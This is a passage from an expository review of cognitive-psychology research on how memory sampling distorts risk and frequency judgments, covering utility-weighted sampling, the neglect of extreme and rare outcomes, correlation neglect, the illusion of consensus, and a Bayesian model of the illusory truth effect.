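Nobandegani and colleagues used the variant to simulate the fourfold pattern of risk preferences. People tend to prefer a gamble to its average payoff when it offers an unlikely gain or a likely loss, and to prefer the sure amount when the gain is likely or the loss unlikely. The variant reproduced this pattern with two draws and a standard curve relating money to utility. In the original tally, one favourable and one unfavourable draw cancel out exactly, but the variant gives slightly more weight to the more extreme draw, so a remembered jackpot outweighs a remembered small loss. The tie breaks in the same direction for any finite N, which may be why the pattern survived in simulations where the person overestimated the number of available draws by a factor of 10⁸. Nobandegani and colleagues also predict that people choosing between a gamble and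 its average payoff will behave similarly after a single draw and after long deliberation, but did not test this experimentally.

The formula's results depend awkwardly on the units of measurement. If the two outcomes above are measured on a scale a hundred times coarser, so that they lie 0.01 and 1 from the average, the ratio for one draw falls from 71 to 14. Changing the scale has the same effect as changing N, so the model needs an independent way to set the scale before it can predict how time pressure should alter recall. The formula also minimises an upper limit on the error, which need not minimise the error itself. In the factory example with one draw, it produces a supporting draw 38 per cent of the time, which is closer to the true 20 per cent than the earlier 50 per cent but still less accurate than fair sampling.

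### From stronger memories to wrong frequencies

Nobody could calculate these proposal distributions before remembering something. Lieder and colleagues suggest that memory learns to approximate them. Each experience leaves a trace whose strength is proportional to how far the outcome was from what the person expected, and stronger traces are recalled proportionally more often. Suppose a gambler expects to break even, has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once, and feels each result in proportion to the money. The losses have a combined strength of 1,345 and the win has a strength of 1,000. The win therefore accounts for 43 per cent of the outcomes the gambler recalls, although it was fewer than one in a thousand of the outcomes that occurred.

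If people judge frequency from the same memories, they should overestimate extreme events. Let e be an event's extremity, its distance from the reference point, on a scale where the average experience has an extremity of 1. Putting the utility-weighted q into the general bias formula for self-normalised estimates gives

(estimated frequency − true frequency) / true frequency ≈ (1/N) · (c − 1/e),

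where c is the average of 1/e over all experiences. The left-hand side is the relative overestimation, which rises with extremity and falls as the person draws more memories. Sufficiently mild events come out too low. An event's own frequency doesn't appear on the right, so the formula predicts the same relative error for a rare event as for a common one of equal extremity.

Lieder and colleagues tested the first of these predictions online. They asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015. Thirty were stressful life events, four were kinds of death, three were mundane events such as having a headache, and two were attention checks, such as being elected president. Participants could earn up to $2 extra for accuracy. They also rated how extreme each event was, from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded 22 people who failed an attention check, then compared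 the remaining participants' estimates for the 37 events that were not attention checks with official statistics.

The more extreme an event, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 37 events but only 0.14 across individual judgments. Relative overestimation was 159 for murder, 35 for fatal accidents and 9 for suicide. However, it was about 1 for the death of a partner, and participants underestimated major injury or illness by 22 per cent, although they rated both at least 85 out of 100 for extremity. The formula can't produce such large differences from such similar ratings unless the ratings greatly compress the differences in utility. The model's largest errors come from a single draw, where the ratio of estimated to true frequency is e. To match the figure for murder, a murder would have to be about 160 times as extreme as an average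 experience. That is conceivable, but the experiment had no measure of utility that could confirm it.

Rarity is a simpler explanation. People who are unsure of a number tend to guess a moderate one, so they overestimate rare things and underestimate common ones. Someone who guesses "one in a thousand" for anything unusual will overestimate a one-in-100,000 event a hundredfold, whether it is a murder or a harmless coincidence. In this study, extremity and frequency were correlated at −0.67. A correlation of −0.69 between frequency and relative overestimation would be enough to produce the whole 0.46 correlation, even if extremity had no effect of its own.

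In the 2018 study, participants underestimated common, mundane events, as both explanations predict. An earlier version of the study had seemed to distinguish between the two. In that version, *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) found a correlation of 0.53 after excluding 17 of 100 people. They argued that a mere pull towards the middle would make people underestimate mundane events, which their participants had not done. The overestimate for murder fell from a factor of 972 in the earlier study to 159 in the 2018 study. The earlier study had asked for a number out of 1,000 adults, so even an answer of one would have been far above the true murder rate.

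Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of an outcome's extremity from the effect of its rarity, so they rely on other experiments in which extreme and ordinary outcomes were equally common.

### Extreme outcomes at equal frequency

Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, asked people to choose repeatedly between doors on a computer screen. One door always gave 20 points and another always took 20. A risky gain door gave 40 points or nothing, and a risky loss door took 40 points or nothing, with equal chance in both cases. In most trials, participants chose between the two gain doors or between the two loss doors, then saw how many points they had won or lost. After six blocks of 48 choices, they reported the first outcome that came to mind for each door and estimated how often each outcome had occurred.

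Most people named the extreme outcome first, although it was no more common than the zero behind the same door. In Lieder and colleagues' account of the results, people also judged the loss of 40, but not the gain of 40, to be more frequent than the zero it alternated with. In the last block, people chose the risky door in 45 per cent of gain trials and 35 per cent of loss trials. The extreme-outcome rule that Madan and colleagues propose accounts for this difference. If the largest gain and the largest loss come to mind too easily, the risky gain door looks better than it is and the risky loss door looks worse.

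A second experiment added 40 points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose anything. The worst outcome was now zero, which had been the middle of the range in the first experiment, and the best was 80. People chose the risky door in 55 per cent of trials with the better pair and 14 per cent with the worse pair. The extremes therefore matter even when neither is a loss. Rarity can't explain the difference, because the probabilities were all one half.

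Lieder and colleagues fitted utility-weighted sampling to the choices, with a sample size of four. The model got the direction of the effects right but exaggerated the distortion of memory. It predicted that people in the first experiment would put the frequency of the extreme gain at 83 per cent and of the extreme loss at 87.5 per cent, when each occurred half the time. In the second experiment it predicted 31 per cent risky choices for the worse pair, about twice the real figure. The learning version, which tracks how expectations change during the task, came closer to people's memories. The best-fitting sample size also varied widely, from one or two draws in some repeated choices to ten for gambles described in writing, so the fits don't establish how many outcomes people usually consider.

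People with a stronger memory bias also showed a stronger bias in their choices. We would expect this if memory drives choice, but sensitivity to reward could also affect both biases, and Lieder and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't settle the question. Madan (2014), in *The influence of reward value on memory and decision making*, lists the causal effect of memory on decisions as a question for future work.

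What counts as extreme depends on the other outcomes in the task. In companion experiments by the same three researchers, adding doors with twice the stakes shrank the difference between gains and losses for the original doors, which had not changed. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026) describes a similar result for a choice between a sure 20 and a risky option that gives 10 or 30. People avoid the risk more when the other outcomes are higher, which makes 10 one of the worst available, than when they are lower, which makes 30 one of the best. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* reports that the bias also lasts, based on a preregistered experiment that tested 277 participants up to seven days after they had learned the options.

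These experiments show that extremity matters when frequency is equal, but the argument from roulette and motorcycle helmets is about outcomes that are both extreme and rare. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested such outcomes in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*. They recruited 250 students, excluded nine who often missed obviously better options, and divided the rest into two groups. In one group, the risky gain door gave 40 points 10 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, while the safe door gave 4. In the other, the risky gain door gave 40 points 90 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, while the safe door gave 36. Each group also had a matching pair of loss doors, so the second group's rare outcome, zero, was in the middle of the range. After every choice, participants saw what both doors would have given.

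| Rare outcome (10 per cent) | Safe alternative | Risky choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 40 (extreme) | Gain of 4 | 24.4% |
| Loss of 40 (extreme) | Loss of 4 | 79.1% |
| 0 instead of a gain of 40 (not extreme) | Gain of 36 | 91.3% |
| 0 instead of a loss of 40 (not extreme) | Loss of 36 | 6.7% |

People in all four conditions behaved as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. They mostly passed up the one-in-ten chance of 40 points and mostly accepted the one-in-ten risk of losing 40. Extremity weakened this tendency but did not reverse it. When the rare outcome was the better one, people took the risk 17.7 percentage points more often if it was also extreme. When it was the worse one, they took the risk 12.2 percentage points less often if it was extreme. Both comparisons are between gains in one group of people and losses in another, so they are weaker evidence about extremity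 than a comparison in which only extremity varied.

This result is hard to explain with utility-weighted sampling. The average outcome in the group with rare extremes was zero, so a gain of 40 has a probability times distance from the average of 0.1 × 40 = 4, and the zero behind the same door has 0.9 × 0 = 0. The gain should therefore have been nearly all that people recalled about the door. Mason and colleagues got a better match from a model in which people draw three past outcomes and compare averages, with the probability of drawing an extreme outcome raised by 5 per cent. Even without that increase, three draws include a one-in-ten outcome only 27 per cent of the time, which explains most of the neglect. The learning model of Lieder and colleagues also allows for people forgetting rare outcomes, which would bring it closer to these data, but people who forget rare disasters lose the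 protection that made recalling extremes worthwhile.

### What people generate before a risky choice

Choices give only indirect evidence about what came to mind. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to produce the outcomes themselves. In two online experiments, with 52 and 51 participants, people read descriptions of eight pairs of gambles, each with a safer and a riskier option. One pair offered a sure £2 or a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of £1 and a 1 per cent chance of £101. Participants imagined each gamble as a jar of labelled balls from which they drew repeatedly, putting each ball back after its draw. They typed the results for two minutes per pair, alternating between the two gambles. They then chose the gamble they would rather play, knowing that the researchers would play out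 one of their choices for a bonus. In the second experiment, they also chose before generating any outcomes.

Spicer and colleagues excluded six people, one from the first experiment and five from the second, who seemed to be typing only the best outcomes. The others produced about 25 outcomes per gamble. They generated likely outcomes more often than unlikely ones, but still produced too many rare outcomes and too few common ones. For each extra percentage point of stated probability, the rate of generation rose by only 0.80 points in the first experiment and 0.70 in the second. People would produce a slope of 0.80 if they drew from the stated probabilities four times out of five and otherwise picked any of the listed outcomes at random.

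After controlling for probability, an outcome's value made no reliable difference to how often people generated it. In the published coefficients, an extra £100 in value went with a rise of less than one percentage point in its share of the generated outcomes, and the confidence intervals allow for at most about three points. People did generate large payoffs too often, but only because they were rare in these gambles. Rarity and extremity overlapped in the frequency study too, and here Spicer and colleagues attribute the effect to rarity.

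In the £101 gamble, the rare win is £99 better than the sure £2, and the likely result is £1 worse. Multiplying each difference by its probability gives 0.99 for both, so if utility is proportional to money, utility-weighted sampling predicts that the £101 should make up half of what people generate. The regression for the first experiment implies about 8 per cent for an outcome of this probability and value, which is well above the stated 1 per cent but well below half.

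Unlike the overall rates, the frequency of the first outcome that people typed for each gamble matched the stated probabilities across participants, with slopes of 1.10 and 0.93, neither reliably different from 1. The outcome's value again had no reliable effect. This counts more heavily against utility-weighted sampling than the overall rates do, because the argument for such sampling is that the most important outcome should come to mind first. If people normally consider only one or two outcomes of a described gamble before choosing, those outcomes may come to mind in proportion to their probabilities, and rare outcomes would be overrepresented only when people continue for longer.

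Successive outcomes were not independent. People repeated the previous outcome 57 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second, compared with the 63 and 60 per cent expected from how often they used each outcome. About 1.5 percentage points of each gap would appear even in random series of this length, because the expected rate is calculated from the same short series, but the rest suggests that people avoided repeating outcomes. In the two gambles with more than two outcomes, people also moved to nearby values more often than expected by chance, and their average step was about £5 smaller than in shuffled versions of the same series. A general test for correlation between earlier and later outcomes found none on average, although 25 to 30 per cent of individual series showed some.

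The outcomes people generated helped predict their choices. Spicer and colleagues compared twelve simple decision rules. The best rule in both experiments was to choose the gamble whose generated outcomes had the higher average utility, with each extra pound adding less utility than the one before. Adding the generated outcomes to the gamble descriptions raised prediction accuracy from 66.9 to 72.1 per cent in the first experiment and from 77.5 to 80.4 per cent in the second. Generating outcomes may also have changed people's preferences. In the second experiment, the share of risky choices rose from about 44 per cent beforehand to 51 per cent afterwards, which would be expected if people had dwelt on rare large wins. The experiment had no control group that chose twice without generating outcomes in between, but people in an older dataset who did so showed no such shift.

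Spicer and colleagues compare these patterns with several models in which people decide by mental sampling:

| Model | What it assumes about sampling | How the generated outcomes compare |
|---|---|---|
| Decision field theory | Attention goes to outcomes in proportion to their true probability, independently each time | Matches first responses; overall rates and dependencies count against it |
| Decision field theory with distraction | Some attention is spread evenly over all outcomes | Matches the excess of rare outcomes, but not the accurate first responses |
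| BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) | People switch between fair, even and other kinds of independent sampling | The even sampling fits; the independence does not |
| Utility-weighted sampling | Extreme outcomes come up more often than their probability warrants | No reliable effect of value |
| Query theory | People ask themselves questions in order, and earlier answers interfere with later ones | Fits in having dependencies, though it makes no numerical prediction here |

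None of these models predicts both unbiased first responses and biased later ones. The two might have different causes. Two minutes is much longer than people usually spend on such a choice, and participants may have been trying to look random or to show every possible result, which would lead them to avoid repetition and include rare outcomes. Participants were also told to imitate draws from a jar, which gave them a reason to follow the stated probabilities that a person weighing up a gamble would not have. The payoffs ranged from a £50 loss to a £256 gain, and participants lost no money when a gamble lost, so no outcome was comparable to death in Russian roulette.

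The task also gave people the probabilities in writing, while Madan and colleagues' participants had to remember the outcomes they had experienced. *The role of memory in distinguishing risky decisions from experience and description* (Madan, Ludvig and Spetch, 2016) notes that people tend to take fewer risks with gains than with losses when they read the odds, but sometimes do the reverse when they learn from experience. If extreme experiences simply leave stronger memory traces, as in the learning model, there is no reason for extremity to affect imaginary draws from a written list. The generated outcomes therefore count against applying utility-weighted sampling to described gambles, an application Lieder and colleagues proposed more tentatively. They leave open whether it describes how people remember real events.

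## The case that people take remembered samples at face value

In utility-weighted sampling, extreme outcomes come to mind too often, but people correct for this by giving each one less weight. On a rival view, memory is just as skewed, but people do little to correct for it. They treat whatever comes to mind as a fair sample, so their beliefs are skewed too. Recalling more outcomes would not reduce this bias, because the larger sample would be skewed in the same way.

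### Accurate counts of unfair samples

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler set out this sampling approach in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000). People can't observe most of the things they want to know about, such as how risky a business is, so they have to infer them from samples drawn from the world or from memory. These samples are seldom representative, because people live closer to some events than to others, notice what is salient, and search in ways that determine what they find.

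Suppose a region has 1,000 factories. A hundred have had strikes, and eight of those have closed. Two others closed without a strike. A newspaper profiles all ten closed factories and a random ten of the survivors. Eight of the closed factories had strikes, as did about one of the survivors, so a reader who counts carefully will find that eight of the nine factories with strikes closed. In the region, the figure is eight in a hundred. The reader counts correctly but does not allow for how the newspaper picked the factories. It picked them by whether they had closed, which made closures fifty times as common in its pages as in the region.

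Fiedler calls this failing metacognitive myopia. In *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm combining advice taking*, Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter describe people as very sensitive to what a sample contains, but not good enough at monitoring and controlling their use of it to evaluate it critically. Monitoring means noticing that something is wrong with a sample, and control means changing the judgment accordingly. In their experiment, 159 people estimated the cost of building a house from two firms' price quotations, some of which were invalid. Participants tried to take in the invalid quotations and correct for them later, although they could have ignored them.

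Unlike resource-rational analysis, this approach looks for the source of error first in how information is distributed in the environment. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, in *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making*, contrast it with accounts that trace bias mainly to the limits of the human mind. A person with unlimited memory and time would still misjudge the strikes if they read only that newspaper.

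Juslin, Winman and Hansson reached a similar position by studying overconfidence. In *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), they propose that people describe their samples accurately but uncritically take the properties of a sample as estimates of the population. They wanted to explain why people are often fairly realistic when they judge how probable something is, but extremely overconfident when they have to produce a range that should contain an unknown number. Hansson, Juslin and Winman describe this puzzle in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003).

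People who take a small sample at face value can give ranges that are too narrow and still estimate proportions correctly on average. Suppose someone remembers the workforces of four similar factories and is nearly certain that a fifth lies between the smallest and the largest. If all five are random draws from the same population, the fifth is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it falls outside the remembered range 40 per cent of the time. In general, the range of N remembered cases contains a new one with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 82 per cent for ten cases. But if the same person is asked how likely the fifth factory is to employ more than 200 people, the proportion among the four remembered factories is right on average, because the proportion in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the proportion in the population.

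The overconfidence in this example disappears as N grows, unlike the error about strikes. So taking samples at face value and having too few of them are not always competing explanations. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) combine the two. In their four experiments, participants sometimes guessed values that, when probed, they showed they knew were the least likely to occur. This can happen when values cluster at two extremes and a person averages a few remembered ones, because the average may fall in the empty middle. They predicted the data better by assuming that people drew a few memories when asked, limited by short-term memory, than by assuming that people had stored a summary of the whole distribution.

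Missing items are harder still to allow for, because nothing in the sample shows that they are missing. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) had participants estimate a number from a set of signals. Some signals did not appear on their screens, but participants could infer something about them. A control group saw equivalent information with every signal on the screen. Some participants corrected fully for the missing signals, but many gave exactly the answer they would have reached by ignoring them. In a later version of the paper, Enke (2020) reports that the unseen signals did not even come to mind for many participants, and that making the problem computationally harder changed how often this happened.

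### How the question affects what people recall

In the factory examples, a memory was equally salient whatever the person was trying to judge. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Memory and Probability*, instead make recall depend on the question. They represent each experience as a list of features, and two experiences are more similar the more features they share. When a person thinks about a hypothesis H, such as "the cause of death was a flood", the probability of recalling an experience e is

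r(e, H) = S(e, H) / Σ S(u, H).

Here S(e, H) is the average similarity between e and the experiences that fit H, and the sum runs over every experience u in memory. All experiences compete for recall, an effect psychologists call interference. Someone trying to recall deaths from floods may instead recall an accidental drowning or a person who survived a flood.

The person draws N memories for each of two hypotheses and discards those that don't fit the hypothesis they were thinking about. If R₁ and R₂ memories remain, the estimated probability of the first hypothesis is R₁/(R₁ + R₂). This is an uncorrected count, with no importance weights. When every memory fits one hypothesis or the other, the success rate for the first is

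r(H₁) = P₁ / (P₁ + k · P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the true shares of the two kinds of memory, and k is the similarity between the two kinds divided by the similarity within the first. The formula for the second hypothesis is the same with the labels swapped.

Suppose that 20 per cent of remembered rumours came true, and that rumours of each kind, true or false, are half as similar to the other kind as to their own (k = 0.5). The success rates are 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33 for true rumours and 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 for false ones. With many draws, the person will estimate that 0.33/(0.33 + 0.89), or 27 per cent, of rumours come true. If the true rumours were twice as similar to one another, the estimate would rise to 36 per cent, although their frequency would be the same. The estimate would be correct if k were 1 for both kinds, because similarity would then make no difference to recall. Otherwise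 it is correct only if the distortions for the two kinds happen to cancel, as they would here if k were 0.9 for true rumours and 0.6 for false ones.

Bordalo and colleagues derive two opposite errors about rare events. People overestimate a rare event when asked about it, because the question brings instances to mind. They neglect one when it belongs to a broad category. A person asked about "causes of death other than floods" may recall heart attacks and never think of tornadoes. In utility-weighted sampling, by contrast, a tornado would come to mind however the question was worded, because it is terrible.

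To test the model, Bordalo and colleagues showed participants 40 images that differed in content and sometimes in colour, then asked for the probability that a random image had some property. They could produce or eliminate the overestimation of rare images by changing how similar the images were. The images people recalled also correlated strongly with the probabilities they gave. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues showed people two groups of images. Making a colour rarer in one group made people remember it more often in the other, which points to interference.

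People can also overreact to news when it reminds them of similar news. In *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann gave participants good and bad signals about imaginary companies, and paired identical signals with the same story and image. A new signal reminded participants of earlier ones with the same story and image, and their beliefs moved too far in its direction.

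These experiments are good evidence that similarity affects recall and that recall goes along with belief, but the model assumes that people don't correct for selective recall. Bordalo and colleagues think this assumption is realistic for one-off estimates, but they note that people who make the same kind of judgment repeatedly may learn, though probably imperfectly, that their memories are selective. They also assume that memory holds events in the proportions in which they occurred, and leave the effects of repetition to future work. If each retelling left its own memory, one report heard four times would count as four reports.

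### Four copies of one report

Suppose a listener thinks the factory is as likely to close as not, and that each independent report of the closure doubles the odds. After four independent reports, the odds are 2⁴ = 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If all four informants are repeating one original report, and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Treating reports that share a source as if they were independent is called correlation neglect. A listener can make this mistake while remembering all four conversations perfectly. Each further copy doubles the listener's odds, so a listener who hears ten copies in total becomes 99.9 per cent sure.

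A retelling can add evidence even when it comes from the same source as the original report. Suppose three colleagues hear the original, and each would pass it on with probability 0.9 if it were true but only 0.6 if it were false, because they sometimes recognise false reports. Each retelling then multiplies the odds that the report is true by 1.5. If the original alone gives odds of 2 to 1, a listener who hears it and all three retellings should reach 2 × 1.5³ = 6.75 to 1, or 87 per cent. To show that people double count, an experimenter therefore has to control what evidence the people or machines repeating a report could add by repeating it.

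In an experiment reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for accurate estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, unbiased but noisy estimate. In the control condition, participants saw all four numbers. In the correlated condition, they saw A's number and three messages, each of which was the average of A's number and one of the others. In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants in the correlated condition saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the other three original numbers by doubling each message and subtracting A's 12. The correct estimate was the average of the originals, 7.75, while the average of the numbers they saw was about 9.9.

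Averaging the messages gives computer A 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25 per cent. In that round the container held 10 items, and the mistaken answer happened to be closer. A's number is as likely to be too low as too high, so over many rounds the mistake does not bias people's estimates in either direction. But it makes the estimates depend too heavily on A, and their variance is 1.75 times as large as it should be. Adding more computers and averaged messages would not fix this, because A's share of the weight would never fall below one half.

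Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who undid the averaging completely, to 1, for someone who ignored it. They also varied the task to find out what made people ignore it:

| What participants faced | Participants | Median neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent numbers (control) | 47 | 0.05 |
| Averaged messages | 47 | 0.68 |
| Averaged messages, triple the stakes | 47 | 0.65 |
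| Averaged messages, simpler task | 47 | 0.00 |
| Averaged messages, with a hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 46 | 0.09 |
| Averaged messages, with advice to work out the computers' own numbers | 47 | 0.00 |
| Three of the numbers multiplied by 1.5 | 46 | 0.00 |

People did not think of the overlap unless something drew their attention to it. Participants did not improve over ten rounds, and tripling the stakes made no difference, but people who received a hint mostly got the arithmetic right. Neglect also varied a good deal between participants. In Enke and Zimmermann's model with two types of participant, 17 per cent showed almost no neglect and the other 83 per cent averaged about 0.8. A variant of the experiment that gave people a prior distribution and an extra intermediary produced a smaller median of 0.39.

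Trading in a market did not remove the error. In one version of the experiment, 288 participants traded assets whose value was the number they had been estimating. Half of them received correlated information, and median neglect in that half was 0.69. Enke and Zimmermann report that prices were too high when double counting made traders optimistic and too low when it made them pessimistic.

The last row of the table is a problem for the broadest version of the face-value view. Enke and Zimmermann included it to test whether people take any distorted number at face value, as work on the sampling approach might suggest. Almost everyone corrected for the multiplication. Another 45 people saw averaged messages to which a machine had added a known constant. In one round the correct estimate was 4,810. Someone who removed the constant but ignored the averaging would answer 3,209, and someone who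 took every number at face value would answer 6,411. The median answer was 3,743. Across the rounds, people generally removed the constant but did not correct for the double counting.

People can therefore correct for a distortion that someone has described to them and that affects each number separately. Correcting for memory is harder, because the participants were given the constant in writing, while people usually don't know how much more often they recall vivid events than dull ones. The experiment shows that people don't accept every sample blindly, but not that they can correct for salience.

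A person who answers accurately may still not have understood the overlap. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, show theoretically that correlation neglect alone always makes people overvalue correlated signals, but that they need not overvalue them if they also overestimate the precision of their information.

### One speaker who sounds like many

A person who knows that several statements share a source can still be influenced by how many there are. In six experiments, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found that people assume a familiar opinion is widespread, even if it is familiar only because one member of a group keeps repeating it. This happened even when participants knew that one speaker had expressed the opinion each time. Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to how readily the opinion comes to mind, rather than to conscious reasoning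 about why someone would repeat it. A speaker who repeats a claim may be unusually sure of it, but participants were judging how common the opinion was, so they had little justification for counting the same person twice.

Unkelbach, Fiedler and Freytag (2007) summed up a similar finding about repeated information in evaluative judgments in their subtitle, "Easy to monitor, hard to control". In Fiedler's terms, people notice the repetition but can't stop it from affecting their evaluation. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, use the same idea to explain why groups make poor choices when each member holds different facts in favour of the best option. Researchers had blamed group dynamics and motivation. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert argue that ordinary learning is enough to explain these choices, because people come to like what they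 have often seen paired with good qualities and fail to control for repetitions of the same quality.

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested how people judge whether a claim is true. In each of five experiments, they divided 240 people equally among three conditions. In the first experiment, one group read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting the opposite. A second group read the same set, but the four favourable articles all cited one expert. A third, the baseline group, read one article on each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

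The table shows how many points each kind of agreement added to the baseline rating. If people ignored repeats of the same source entirely, the third column would be all zeros.

| Claim | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy will improve | +15 | +13 |
| Sweden should adopt a tax policy (student essays) | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, with participants naming the sources first | +14 | +11 |
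| Japan's economy, only people who had called different sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
| There was a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

Forgetting does not explain the results for the economy and the tax policy. Participants recognised the sources they had read at rates well above chance, and in the first experiment the pattern was the same among those who identified every source correctly. But the experiments can't rule out that people partly discounted the repeated source. The average gap between the two columns in the first three rows is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4, so the discount may have been up to two fifths. Yousif and colleagues did find a partial discount in the third experiment after removing the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings.

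The fourth experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Before reading anything, half of the participants said that articles citing different sources would be more believable than articles citing the same one. Yousif and colleagues found no significant difference in how these participants responded to the two kinds of agreement, and concluded that the participants failed to apply their own principle. But each condition had only about 40 of these participants, and with samples of that size, a gap of 6 points is compatible with anything from no discount for shared sources to about three quarters of a full discount.

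### When people discount a shared source

The bear experiment used the same design, but participants discounted most of the repetition. Only someone who was at the school could have seen the bear, so an article that repeats one witness adds hardly any evidence. A journalist who cites an economist, however, may have checked whether the economist is any good. Yousif and colleagues tried to remove this possibility by using student essays about the tax policy, but they concede that students might have picked the most persuasive source. Repeating claims selectively does add evidence, as in the example of the colleagues who sometimes spot nonsense.

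Participants may also have doubted that the different experts were independent, since economists often work from the same data. In a later study, reported in Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, Saoirse Connor Desai and her team reduced the illusion by telling people how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. Doubts about independence would explain why people gave different experts too little extra credit, but not why one expert, cited four times, added 13 points to the baseline. To explain that, people would also need a reason to trust an expert more when others keep citing them, and some participants in such studies have given repeated citation as a reason in writing.

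The number of repetitions matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people made-up social media posts about genetically modified crops. Participants first saw one post on each side, then nine more for one side in three batches of three. Some participants saw a different expert cited in every post on that side, while others saw the same expert cited each time. The first batch raised confidence by similar amounts in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. The pattern held for the 132 people who saw mostly favourable posts and the 146 who saw mostly unfavourable ones.

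People in this study distinguished between the two kinds of agreement only once the repetition was obvious, and they kept the confidence they had gained from the first three repeats. The analysis also left out people who misremembered which experts they had seen, so it may overstate how well the public would do. Participants' explanations, which two AI language models sorted into categories, showed a strong preference for independent experts.

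People vary in their ability to take account of whether sources are independent. For *How Convincing Is a Crowd* (2025), Alister and colleagues asked 78 American adults to evaluate 60 real claims using posts from people who disagreed, agreed independently, or agreed based on shared sources. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, independent agreement was slightly more persuasive on average, but only 23 per cent of participants consistently preferred it.

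People also take some account of why others agree. In six experiments with 1,197 British participants, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025, *How wise is the crowd*) found that people infer accuracy and competence from agreement, but less so if the informants were systematically biased. Richardson et al. (2025) call the existing results mixed for cases where each person speaks after hearing the others, and suggest that people may be more vigilant when they can use their everyday understanding of why others conform.

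Presenting information differently can sometimes remove the need for a correction. In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer asked people to divide money between investments whose returns were correlated. People who read a description of the probabilities neglected the correlation, but those who drew sample outcomes from the joint distribution took it into account as standard theory prescribes. Each draw showed how the investments had done together, so the correlation was visible in the sample and people could take the sample at face value without neglecting it.

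## What weighted memory sampling predicts about repeated false claims

Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, tries to use memory sampling to explain the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer. The paper, which Madhyastha labels work in progress, proposes that a person judges a claim by recalling a few statements, and that emotional, recent or often repeated statements come to mind too often. The published formula does not produce the effect because it fully corrects for this oversampling. A repaired version does, and its predictions depend on whether people recall too few statements or fail to correct for the oversampling.

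### The Bounded Pragmatic Listener

Madhyastha's Bounded Pragmatic Listener model extends Rational Speech Act theory, in which listeners interpret what they hear by asking why the speaker chose to say it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), for instance, found that weak evidence for a conclusion reduced belief in it, but only among participants who expected speakers to offer the strongest evidence they had.

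Let u be a claim, and let w stand for whether it is true or false. S(u | w) is the probability that a speaker would make the claim in each case. The listener combines this likelihood with a prior, as in Bayes' rule:

belief in w after hearing u ∝ Ŝ(u | w) · P̃(w).

The hat marks an estimate and the tilde a simplified prior. Three limits separate this listener from an ideal one. Recursion depth is the number of layers of a speaker's intent that the listener can follow, from simply accepting a statement to asking what the speaker wants people to think everyone believes. Prior compression determines how much of a detailed prior the listener keeps, as opposed to falling back on even odds. The third limit is the sample size N. Instead of working out S(u | w) exactly, the listener recalls N statements and computes

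Ŝ(u | w) = (1/N) · Σ S(uᵢ | w) / q(uᵢ), with each uᵢ drawn from q.

The proposal distribution q favours salient statements:

q(u) ∝ S(u | w) · φ(u), where

φ(u) = 1 + emotion + log(1 + repetitions) + recency.

Emotion and recency each run from 0 to 1, so a dull, old statement that nobody has repeated has a salience of 1. With natural logarithms, one repetition raises this to 1.69, nine to 3.30 and 27 to 4.33. Two repetitions add 1.1, while emotion can add at most 1. These relative sizes are assumptions, not estimates from recall data.

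Madhyastha argues that repeating a false claim makes it more salient, so it dominates the sample. This inflates the estimated probability that a speaker would make the claim if it were false, which moves the listener towards believing it. Madhyastha therefore describes the illusory truth effect as a predictable consequence of drawing finitely many samples from a salience-weighted proposal distribution.

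### Why salience cancels

The second step fails because the formula divides each draw by q. This is ordinary importance sampling, which is unbiased at every N, so the average estimate is

Σ q(u) · S(u | w) / q(u) = Σ S(u | w) = 1.

The sum covers everything a speaker might say, so the probabilities add up to 1. The average is therefore 1 whether the claim is true or false, no matter how salient it is or how few statements the listener recalls.

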